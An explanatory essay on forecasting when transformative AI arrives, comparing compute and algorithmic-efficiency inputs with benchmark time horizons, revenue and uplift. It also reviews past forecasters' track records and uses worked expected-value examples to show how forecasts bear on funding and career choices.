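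METR's human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the AI models cost between $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and $40 for o3. But costs climbed steeply as the models approached the longest tasks they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it failed half the time.

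On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending explains part of METR's trend. But the chart covers only a few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were provisional, so those models may be several times cheaper than the chart shows.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that people often misread the rising cost of running AI. A person also charges more for a longer job, so if AI does tasks twice as long for twice the money, its cost relative to a human hasn't changed. Developers can repeat this kind of improvement without making AI uncompetitive with human labor. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its graphs use invented numbers to illustrate the idea,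 so they aren't evidence that it happened.

Ord's hourly rate already allows for the length of the task, so the objection doesn't refute his result. No one has yet done the same calculation for many models and plotted the results by release date. Until someone does, we can estimate how much costs would delay a forecast date. If o3's rate of $350 an hour is right and a buyer needs two attempts on average, the effective rate is $700 an hour. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, AI would undercut the $120 engineer after nine to thirteen months. A delay of about a year matters to an employer, but it is smaller than the disagreement over which trend to extrapolate. The delay would be longer if each new model started out more expensive relative to people than the one before.

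### From compute growth to longer tasks

Ord's figures show how much compute an improvement needs. To predict when that improvement will arrive, a forecaster also has to know how growth in compute translates into growth in ability. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derive a simple rule for this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

They make two assumptions. The first is that a model's time horizon *h* depends only on effective compute:

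*h* = *F*(*A* × *T*)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *T* is training compute and *F* can be any smooth function. The second assumption is that developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

rate of improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

This is a standard formula from the economics of innovation. The larger *λ* is, the more an increase in experiments speeds up progress. The larger *β* is, the harder it becomes to find improvements as algorithms get better.

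Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If experiments grow at a steady rate, efficiency settles at the pace that keeps this ratio constant:

growth of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of *E*

(Growth here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm.) So efficiency grows faster only if experiments do.

Now let *s* be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers divide their research compute between training and experiments in fixed shares, *T* and *E* grow at the same rate, and

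growth of *h* = *s* × (1 + *λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so *s* must have been roughly constant too, which means *F* is approximately a power law over that range. If *s* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

### A test within model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *s* is constant using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes built with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. If *s* is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

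The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (an R² of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. To correct for this, they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same prediction error, which raised R² to 0.949.

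They estimate *s* at about 0.45. With the same methods, a developer needs 4.6 times as much compute to double the horizon. Doubling accuracy takes a millionfold increase, so the apparent return on compute depends greatly on the choice of measure. A small cut in prediction error can accompany a large increase in the length of tasks a model can finish.

The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They ran METR's own tasks only on Llama, less carefully than METR usually does. The forecast depends just as much on whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, and comparing models with the same algorithms can't show that.

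### What a slowdown does to the date

Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as *The Information* reported them in September 2025. In those plans, growth continues near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under the rule, models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend, because models reach that level later and so more of the progress comes after growth slows.

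Increasing the time horizon from 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements, to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the increase takes 13.5 months. If compute growth halves at the start, each doubling takes eight months and the increase takes 27 months.

The researchers also tried letting *s* fall as compute rises, because the flattening in their data was weak evidence that it does. Harder tasks then need disproportionately more compute, and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. If returns to compute are falling, the delay in their main forecast is therefore closer to a minimum.

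New data also undermine the headline dates. The forecast extended a seven-month doubling time from models available in 2025. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, even the slow 196-day doubling time gives a one-month horizon in February 2028, about when OpenAI planned for compute growth to slow. A slowdown that late would hardly delay the one-month horizon, but it would delay longer ones. Reaching a horizon of a working year takes another 3.6 doublings, or 23 months on the slow trend and 46 if compute growth halves, which moves the date from January 2030 to the end of 2031.

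A change in OpenAI's plans would matter mainly if it changed when the slowdown begins. Raising every future year's budget by the same proportion gives a one-time boost but doesn't change the later growth rate. Postponing the slowdown by two years would remove most of the delay to horizons that models reach during those two years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, so there is no sign of an early slowdown. But that figure includes the cost of serving users, and it is weak evidence about 2028.

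### Horizons have grown faster than compute

The rule also implies that growth in research compute should have sped up, because horizons have grown faster since 2024.

Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at almost the same rate from 2018 to 2025. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3-fold a year. If compute and horizons kept growing at the same rate, research compute would have to grow about sevenfold a year for the horizon to double every 4.2 months, roughly its pace between early 2025 and early 2026 when METR's public tasks are excluded. METR's estimate of an 89-day doubling time would require 17-fold growth a year.

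OpenAI's compute hasn't grown nearly that fast. By Epoch AI's conversion, its total computing power rose 17-fold in the *two* years to the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. Its research compute may have grown more slowly still, by perhaps 2.3- to 2.7-fold in 2025, judging from OpenAI's spending on it and the fall in hardware prices. Anthropic, which made the models with the 60-minute and 12-hour horizons, has increased its compute spending about fourfold a year. Even allowing for cheaper chips, that implies compute growth of less than sevenfold a year.

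The proportional rule fails its first test on later data, at least over a year or two. One likely reason is that the researchers counted compute for training and experiments but not for inference, while METR lets each model keep working until its results stop improving. If new models can make use of longer reasoning, horizons rise without any increase in research compute. Ord thinks developers can't repeat that gain for long. Better training data and more efficient reinforcement learning would also raise horizons, and those gains might last.

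A forecaster can still use the rule to estimate how much a slowdown in chips would reduce horizon growth. It gives a poor estimate of the pace before the slowdown, and recent measurements are a better source for that. If inference or data drove much of the progress after 2024, halving compute growth may cut horizon growth by less than half.

### When AI does the research

AI systems may also have begun to speed up the research. The proportional rule excludes this by assuming that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly by including human staff and found that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45%. They don't model AI researchers, and they say the forecast holds only until AI can drive rapid progress without more compute.

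The AI Futures Model, which the group behind *AI 2027* released in December 2025, includes the effect of AI on AI research. Until AI can do all of a company's coding, the model uses effective compute to project AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete. AI coders let the company run experiments faster, though the experiments still need chips. The model then tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. If AI systems improve quickly at this, they make more progress with the same chips, and horizon growth no longer tracks compute growth.

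*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, asks whether this feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of compute. Davidson's model has a similar threshold for the case in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues' version covers partial automation, and it requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

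- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index
- the ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7

Algorithmic efficiency is assumed to grow in proportion to research inputs, because both have roughly tripled each year. In Epoch AI's data, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points for each e-fold increase in efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling. For one doubling of efficiency to lead to more than another doubling, each ECI point must therefore increase research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. At 15% a point, a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research effort, which is enough to double efficiency again.

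Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very likely overestimating. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold gain would be only 4% a point. Research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research depends on more than engineers.

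But 9% is an average, and the effect is probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, it averaged 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold could also be lower. Multiplying the paper's yearly efficiency growth by 6.5 implies that better algorithms add about 7 ECI points a year, half of the frontier's yearly rise of 14. Training compute would have to account for the rest, but it grew slowly in most leading models after GPT-4. If algorithms accounted for 11 of the 14 points and research inputs still tripled each year, the threshold would be about 10%. But research inputs have probably been growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely in the period up to mid-2026, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule one out.

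Feedback can matter well before it reaches the threshold. At 9% a point, each doubling of efficiency provides about 0.56 of the research effort needed for another, measured in doublings. If a developer then doubled all its other research inputs, its algorithms would eventually be almost five times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, compared with twice as efficient without feedback. If the strength of the feedback stayed constant, efficiency growth would still be proportional to growth in these other inputs, so halving the growth of all of them would halve the growth of efficiency. But if the feedback is getting stronger, progress can speed up even while compute grows at a constant rate. This may partly explain why horizons have outpaced compute.

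In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would mean little for the pace of research, while a rise from 0.3% to 30% would mean OpenAI had moved a large part of its research compute to AI coders, possibly away from experiments.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they reduced that step's compute to zero, the total would fall by half and efficiency would only double. Further progress would then depend on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short-lived accelerations because AI will be better at some parts of the work, particularly those where a computer can check the result quickly. For the same reason,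 they think an acceleration is more likely to begin in a narrow set of abilities, such as programming and mathematics, than across the economy.

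## Deciding how much weight the inputs deserve

Time horizons began to grow faster in 2024 without a matching change in the growth of compute, so a forecaster who watched only inputs would have missed the acceleration. But time horizons alone provide no way to estimate what happens when chips run short. Most forecasters therefore use both kinds of evidence and have to decide how much weight to give each.

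### What inputs do better

The best reason to give inputs a central place is that they help cause progress. Suppose new export controls halved the supply of chips for three years. A line fitted to benchmark scores would continue as before, because the fit doesn't depend on chips. A forecaster using a rule like the one Whitfill and colleagues derived could at least estimate the delay, even though that rule did badly on recent data.

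Outsiders can also watch data centres being built, even in countries where companies publish little. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Forecasters have no comparable way to observe the benchmark scores of 2028 in advance. But watching construction helps only as far ahead as construction takes, about five years at most. A forecaster who projects chip supply into the late 2030s is extrapolating, just like someone who projects test scores.

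Two other advantages of compute data are smaller than they look. The record of training compute is decades longer than METR's record of time horizons, but the part from before 2012 is of little use for estimating the current pace. Compute has no maximum score, so it can't saturate, but it can become less informative, as it did with GPT-5. Saturation is also less of a problem for an index such as Epoch AI's than for a single benchmark.

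Forecasts based on inputs also change less with each new model. METR's public tasks alone added almost five hours to the measured time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, while one model release hardly affects a trend in chip sales. This stability is an advantage if the swings are noise. But when reasoning models arrived, part of the swing was real, and a forecast that did not change was wrong. Forecasts of *effective* compute are also less stable than forecasts of chip sales, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

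### What inputs miss

The usual objection to inputs is that nobody knows how many FLOP would be enough. Toby Ord makes a similar complaint about benchmarks. In a July 2026 interview, he discussed fourteen mistakes he often sees in AI forecasting, including extrapolating a trend with no clear endpoint. Even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to human-level AI. Another mistake is assuming the current benchmark is the last one. AI systems have repeatedly gone from poor to near-perfect scores, and people have then noticed another ability the systems lacked. Ord thinks this could happen one more time or ten more times.

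He also warned against assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. Some of the growth in AI compute came from companies moving existing chip production over to AI, which they can't keep doing. His other warnings apply to every method. For instance, forecasters discard error bars or use the same words for very different kinds of AI.

We can compare the two finish-line problems in years. Cotra's lifetime and long-horizon anchors have medians of 10^28 and 10^37 FLOP. Crossing that gap takes almost nine years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and about 23 years if it grows 2.5-fold. For time horizons, a similarly generous range might run from one working month to a 40-year career of 80,000 hours. That is about nine doublings, which take a little over two years on METR's fastest trend and just under five on its slowest. By this measure, the benchmark forecaster has the smaller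 problem, but only if some horizon in that range would be enough for transformative AI. If transformative AI needs an ability that software tasks don't test, none of them may be enough.

Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency weakens forecasts based on inputs, but not extrapolations of benchmark scores. Those scores already reflect better methods and data, so a forecaster can extrapolate them without knowing how much these contributed. She does need to know how much they contributed to predict what will happen if compute growth slows.

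Poor disclosure also affects estimates of inputs more than measures of capability. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies now own most AI supercomputers, and they say little about how they use them. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was by then a year old, but described its uncertainty as extremely wide. By contrast, anyone can test a model once its developer releases it, though companies keep some models to themselves, so public scores can lag behind the best systems.

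Benchmark scores also reflect the benefit of longer reasoning, which training compute doesn't measure, but they don't always show what that reasoning cost. A forecaster who uses benchmark scores should therefore record the cost of each answer, and one who uses inputs should track inference compute separately.

### Which trend?

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks people who expect very capable AI within a few years haven't answered the basic question "which trend do we extrapolate?" He wants to know when AI will fully automate remote work, but no benchmark measures that. Labour's share of the American economy comes closer, but extrapolating its trend would put full automation a century or more away. He suspects that people are extrapolating how impressive AI seems to them.

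Erdil prefers to use revenue, particularly Nvidia's, because Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter and sells to most of the industry. Revenue also gives him an endpoint he can estimate. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do remotely. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives about $30 trillion, which he lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. When he wrote, shortly after *AI 2027* appeared, exponential growth would have taken Nvidia's revenue to that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, its revenue had risen by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

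The assumed slowdown in revenue growth affects the timeline much more than the assumed revenue threshold. Seven doublings take seven years if revenue doubles every year, but 26 years if the first takes a year and the growth rate then falls 30% with each doubling. Raising the threshold from $20 trillion to $30 trillion adds only a little more than half a doubling. Erdil's precedent for the slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. His median estimate for full automation of remote work is about 20 years, and he gives it a 30% chance within ten.

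One reader objected that Nvidia's revenue is itself an input, since it measures what companies spend on AI, not what AI produces. This seems right. Erdil's other main calculation also relies on inputs. He expects AI work to overtake human work in economic importance around when AI chips perform as much computation as all human brains combined. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is about 10^25 FLOP/s. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy ten times that amount in 20 years. This calculation applies Moravec's comparison to the whole workforce, so the case for long timelines also depends on an estimate of how much compute is enough.

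AI developers' own revenue would be a better output measure, but Erdil noticed that it had stayed at roughly $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent since ChatGPT's release, even though models had become much more capable. As long as that holds, a revenue trend mostly reflects how many chips companies have installed.

The AI Futures researchers compare three output measures in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). They give the most weight to *uplift*, or how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. They find it easier to say how much uplift would amount to fully automated coding than how much revenue or how long a time horizon would. Uplift also seems to rise more regularly with effective compute than time horizons do. Time horizons are easier to measure, though, and test coding ability more directly than revenue does. The researchers use inputs to estimate how fast AI progresses and outputs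 to define the level it has to reach, so they don't have to choose between them.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on topics related to catastrophic risks. Three of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the answers of just over 30 superforecasters with Cotra's numbers. The last column of the table adds later estimates.

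| Input | Superforecasters' median | Cotra | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Doubling time of that spending | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | 0.8 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | Both wrong by 2023 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 to 2.5 years |
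| Halving time of the compute needed for a fixed result | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | About 0.7 years |

The spending forecast proved too low even before its deadline, as Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of leading training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At the superforecasters' growth rate, spending would rise from $35 million to only about $300 million by 2050. Judging from Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI alone spent about $480 million on its final training runs in 2024.

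The other rows are less clear-cut. The tournament question used a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which explains most of the difference between their figures for FLOP per dollar. The long-run rates extend to 2050 or beyond, so nobody can grade them fully yet. So far, prices have fallen faster than the superforecasters expected. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the decline at 30% a year, which halves the price in just under two years. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about efficiency and still seem to have been too cautious. However, their question was about image recognition, while the fastest later estimates are for language models.

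The forecasters had sensible reasons for expecting low spending. According to Hadshar's discussion of the tournament, some noted that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or to a shortage of training text. One observed that the trend OpenAI had published in 2018 implied a training run costing $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which was more than the biggest companies' budgets.

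Erdil's question therefore applies to inputs too. Extrapolating OpenAI's trend would have given an answer more than a thousand times too high. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), published three months after the tournament closed, used data from 2009 to 2022 and found that costs had grown about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the $4.6 million that one team gave as the cost of GPT-3 in 2020 would grow to about $480 million in 2024. This would have been a much better forecast than $35 million, but a forecaster in 2022 would have had to know which trend to trust.

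The errors had a large effect on the date. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, its median moved from 2050 to about 2090. In Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, the median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers and to 2052 with the experts'. The most important difference in both models was growth in spending. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's was 34% to 91%. Both ranges were below the actual growth since 2016, which was about 140%.

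The superforecasters doubted the inputs, and they evidently didn't believe either model. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI (which the survey defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year) a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. Cotra's model gives 35% with their inputs, and the Direct Approach gives 53%. The superforecasters' direct answers were also inconsistent with each other. About 26% gave human-level AI at least even odds by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

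The same people also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened on four AI tests, and experts in the field had given 24.6%. The largest miss was on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This is also the closest thing to a resolved arrival date in the tournament, and there is still no track record for forecasts of transformative AI itself.

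Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, may have had the same trouble with inputs. In one tournament, their forecasts for 2023 and 2025 did well on slow-moving quantities such as population but badly on AI training compute and the speed of the fastest supercomputer. A language model graded the forecasts, so this is only weak evidence.

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have resolved. On these, individual participants did no better than an algorithm that simply continued the current trend, and even the group median didn't clearly beat it. The choice of questions somewhat favored the algorithm, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy. But people who were accurate in the short run didn't hold consistently different views about long-run risks, so we can't use accuracy on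 questions about 2024 to settle a dispute about 2040.

### One-year forecasts

Forecasters did better when they looked only one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
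|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Survey respondents correctly expected rapid progress on every benchmark, though some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. Their revenue forecasts were off by almost a factor of two, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Cotra, who took part in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been slightly too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. So far, people haven't found revenue trends easier to predict than benchmarks, even though revenue trends may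 have a clearer endpoint.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected it later. The two groups may disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores mean, and one year of scores isn't enough to resolve that disagreement.

*AI 2027* is unusual because it made numerical predictions about both inputs and outputs, and its predictions for 2025 were more accurate about compute than about what developers would get from it. When the AI Futures Project graded those predictions, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Growth in compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, well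 short of the predicted 85%. Uplift was also behind, mainly because the researchers had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

The overall grade depends on how much weight compute gets, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about it. Averaging all the predictions equally gives a pace of 75%. The researchers instead averaged within each category first, which gave a lower figure. They explained that they are mostly uncertain about how capable a given amount of compute will make an AI system, and that they can observe capability directly.

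In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in compute and staff slows as the authors expect. This grade applies to the scenario, which differs from the authors' forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they *began* writing.

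A year can also be too short to tell which way a forecast is wrong. Progress in 2025 was slower than in *AI 2027*, and *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the published predictions it checked for that year had also overestimated AI. That sample is skewed, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish predictions about the near future. In 2026 the error reversed. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Cotra's mid-January forecast of time horizons already looked too conservative by early March.

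### Choosing weights for a decision

How much weight an input deserves depends mainly on the decision's time horizon. A forecaster can start with the evidence that is most reliable over that horizon and enter a range for every uncertain number. She can then vary one number at a time to see which changes the forecast date most, and spend her effort there. She should also backtest the method by running it on the data available at some earlier date and comparing the answer with what happened. Before she sees new evidence, she should write down what would change the weights. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which assesses a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, states in advance what would overturn each of the scorecard's verdicts.

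Suppose a funder wants to know whether AI will have a time horizon of one working year on software tasks by the end of 2028, about two years away. METR's three trends give November 2027, September 2028 and January 2030. The choice of trend matters much more than a factor-of-two error in the latest horizon, which would move the date by only three to six and a half months. A compute slowdown in 2028 could change the answer only on the middle trend, which meets the deadline by a few months. The fastest trend reaches one working year before 2028, and the slowest misses the deadline even without a slowdown.

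For this question, benchmarks might get about 80% of the weight and inputs 20%, mainly to check that the expected hardware is arriving. The backtest gives a reason to doubt the slowest trend, since a similar trend gave a horizon 3.6 times too short over the year to February 2026. If most of the probability goes to the other two trends, the answer is "more likely than not". Inputs should get more weight if a long pause or a failure in chip supply begins before 2028. If the funder's real interest is finished work, the horizon should count for less and tests such as Epoch AI's staff tasks for more.

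Inputs deserve more weight in a fifteen-year forecast. If task horizons doubled every 196 days until 2041, they would exceed a million working years, a figure that is no help in judging what AI could do. We can at least use inputs to reason about limits.

Take Cotra's middle requirement of 10^35 FLOP in 2020 terms. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was worth about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in those terms. Suppose efficiency keeps improving at that rate and training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales. The requirement then becomes affordable in about 2032. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

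| Number changed | Low value | Date | High value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute per year | 1.5× | 2034 | 5× | 2030 |
| Growth in efficiency per year, from 2020 | 1.5× | 2038 | 6× | 2029 |
| Compute required | 10^32 FLOP | 2028 | 10^37 FLOP | 2034 |

Changing the efficiency assumption moves the date most, by nine years, so the forecaster should study efficiency before refining her estimates of chip supply. None of these changes alone pushes the date past 2041. But slower compute growth may also slow efficiency growth, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. If both grow only 1.5-fold a year, the date moves to 2046, or to 2052 if the requirement is also 10^37 FLOP.

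Inputs might deserve about half the weight here. The rest should go to revenue trends, evidence about how much useful work AI does, and the possibility that current methods will never be enough, however much compute developers have. Ord's 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. These weights are judgements, because nobody has graded a modern forecast over fifteen years. Moravec's much older forecasts suggest caution about the compute requirement in particular.

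OpenAI's plans imply that its compute will start growing more slowly around 2028, which may provide a better test. Inputs deserve more weight in long-run forecasts if growth in time horizons and uplift slows too, and less if they keep growing at the old pace for two or three years without a large rise in the cost of each task.

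## Using the forecast to set priorities

Two forecasters can agree that the median date for transformative AI is fourteen years away and still lead a funder to opposite choices. The median is only the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. A project's value depends on how much of the probability lies before the project pays off, and on how much the project would help if AI arrived later:

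expected value = sum over arrival periods of (chance that AI arrives in the period × good the project then does)

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. One takes a year and produces emergency plans for today's leading AI companies and governments. The plans help most if AI arrives soon, before they go out of date. The other is an eight-year programme that trains specialists. It achieves nothing if AI arrives before they finish, and it loses some value after 20 years as people leave the field. The table gives the good each project does, in invented units, and two forecasts of when AI will arrive:

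| Transformative AI arrives | Plans | Training | Gradual forecast | Split forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 years from now | 10 | 0 | 20% | 45% |
| 8–20 years from now | 4 | 10 | 60% | 10% |
| More than 20 years from now | 1 | 8 | 20% | 45% |

Under the gradual forecast, the plans are worth (0.2 × 10) + (0.6 × 4) + (0.2 × 1) = 4.6 and the training is worth 7.6. Under the split forecast, the plans are worth 5.35 and the training 4.6. Both forecasts have a median of 14 years if probability is spread evenly across the middle period. The plans become worth more than the training when each of the outer periods has more than a 40% probability.

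The values in the table matter as much as the probabilities. If hardly anyone else works on the problem over the next eight years, the plans might do more good than the table assumes. On the gradual forecast, the two projects would tie if the plans were worth 25 units in the first period instead of 10. Forecasters call the good that an effort does in each scenario its *leverage*.

### Decisions instead of deadlines

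A worked example on the blog Multiplier shows how quickly leverage can reverse a ranking. Someone who wants to work on AI policy is considering a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036, when its effect disappears. If they treat a median date of late 2033 as a deadline, they can start work at once and work for seven years, or study first and work for five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven.

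The author of the post then replaces the deadline with a distribution of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. They will make some of these before the technology arrives and others afterwards, when they choose how to use it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031, but he expects many of the important decisions to come later:

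| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the leverage adjustment, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, slightly below the degree's 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the adjustment, starting immediately scores about 87 and the degree about 61.

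The leverage figures are weak. The author adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of one funder's staff, and concedes that they may be completely wrong. But the conclusion would hold with a factor much smaller than three. The degree loses its lead if a year's work before 2029 does just 1.2 times as much good as a year's work in 2029–2036.

### How a compute slowdown changes the odds

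Some people draw a similar split forecast from trends in compute. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, starts from the two main causes of AI progress, compute and research on algorithms. Both are growing very quickly. The compute available for training and running AI rises about threefold a year, and the number of researchers is climbing too. It argues that developers are most likely to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, while these inputs are growing fastest. That growth probably can't continue much beyond 2030.

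Chip supply may sharply limit growth in computing power. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, might be able to supply only enough of them for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that two years of today's progress would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also stops growing quickly. *Slowdown After 2028* projects a sharper slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

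A simple model shows how slower growth changes the yearly chance of arrival. Suppose a forecaster has little idea how much effective compute is enough, and gives each further order of magnitude a 10% chance of being sufficient if everything before it wasn't. Today effective compute grows about 15-fold a year (fivefold from compute and threefold from efficiency), or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Suppose that from the end of 2030 compute and efficiency each grow only 1.5-fold a year, or 0.35 orders of magnitude together:

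| | Growth continues | Growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of arrival up to 2030 | 12% | 12% |
| Yearly chance after 2030, if AI hasn't arrived | 12% | 4% |
| Total chance by the end of 2030 | 39% | 39% |
| Total chance by the end of 2040 | 82% | 58% |

In 2025, one forecaster used similar reasoning to estimate about a 30% chance that the hundredfold increase in training compute still to come by around 2030 would be enough.

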